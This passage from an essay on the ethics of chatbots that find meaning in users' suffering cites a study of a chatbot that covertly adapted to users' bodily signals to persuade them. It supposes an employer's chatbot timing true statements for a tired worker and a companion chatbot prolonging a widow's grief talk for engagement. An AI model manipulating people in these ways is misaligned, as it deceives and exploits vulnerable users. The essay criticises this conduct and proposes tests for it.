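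Sometimes what needs to be disclosed is how or when something is said. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot adapted to users' bodily signals without telling them. They rated it more persuasive, and it asked fewer questions. An employer's chatbot could say only true things to a worker and still time them for when the worker was most tired.

Someone's reaction to being told how he was influenced can mislead in the same way as his later approval. A worker who now believes that pain makes a man of him may be grateful to learn that the chatbot taught him so. A better test is how he would have reacted before he held that belief.

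The clearest difference between the two cases is whether anyone can still remove the cause. Nobody can bring back the widow's husband, but the employer can buy a lifting aid. What other people could do matters because the worker himself may be unable to afford to quit. Each part of the suffering also has to be considered separately. The widow's debts and empty evenings may be fixable, and a chatbot that found meaning in those would be doing her a disservice. This test can't settle every case. A runner could end her pain by stopping, yet telling her at the thirty-fifth kilometre that she is getting tougher is ordinary encouragement. If the cause is removable, the chatbot should make sure the person knows about the remedy before it talks about meaning, as the runner already does.

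Suspicion is fair when the speaker gains from the person's acceptance. The employer saves the price of the lifting aid and keeps an experienced worker. The company behind the widow's chatbot benefits if she comes back every evening, which may give it a reason to keep her talking about her grief long after she would have been better off seeing friends. But gain doesn't prove manipulation. A therapist is paid too, and a surgeon who profits from operating may be right that a patient should put up with the recovery. When the speaker gains, someone who doesn't should check the claim, so the worker ought to hear about his back from a physiotherapist the employer doesn't pay.

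Finally, the person has to be free to decide that the suffering is pointless. Under the constitution, Claude should respect a user's right to reach their own conclusions through their own reasoning. The elderly doctor could have answered Frankl's question by saying that his wife would have managed perfectly well without him, and Frankl would then have had nothing to build on. If the widow replies, "No, it isn't making me stronger, it's just horrible," a decent friend would agree that it is horrible. A chatbot that kept offering her other benefits would be treating her answer as an obstacle. Developers could test for this by having simulated users reject the comfort and counting how often the chatbot tries again.

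This freedom needs one limit. A widow may be right that her grief has no point, but she may be in danger if she decides that her life has no point. A chatbot shouldn't accept that conclusion out of respect for her reasoning. It should ask whether she is thinking of killing herself and help her reach someone who can be with her that night. It can do this without telling her that losing her husband was good for her.
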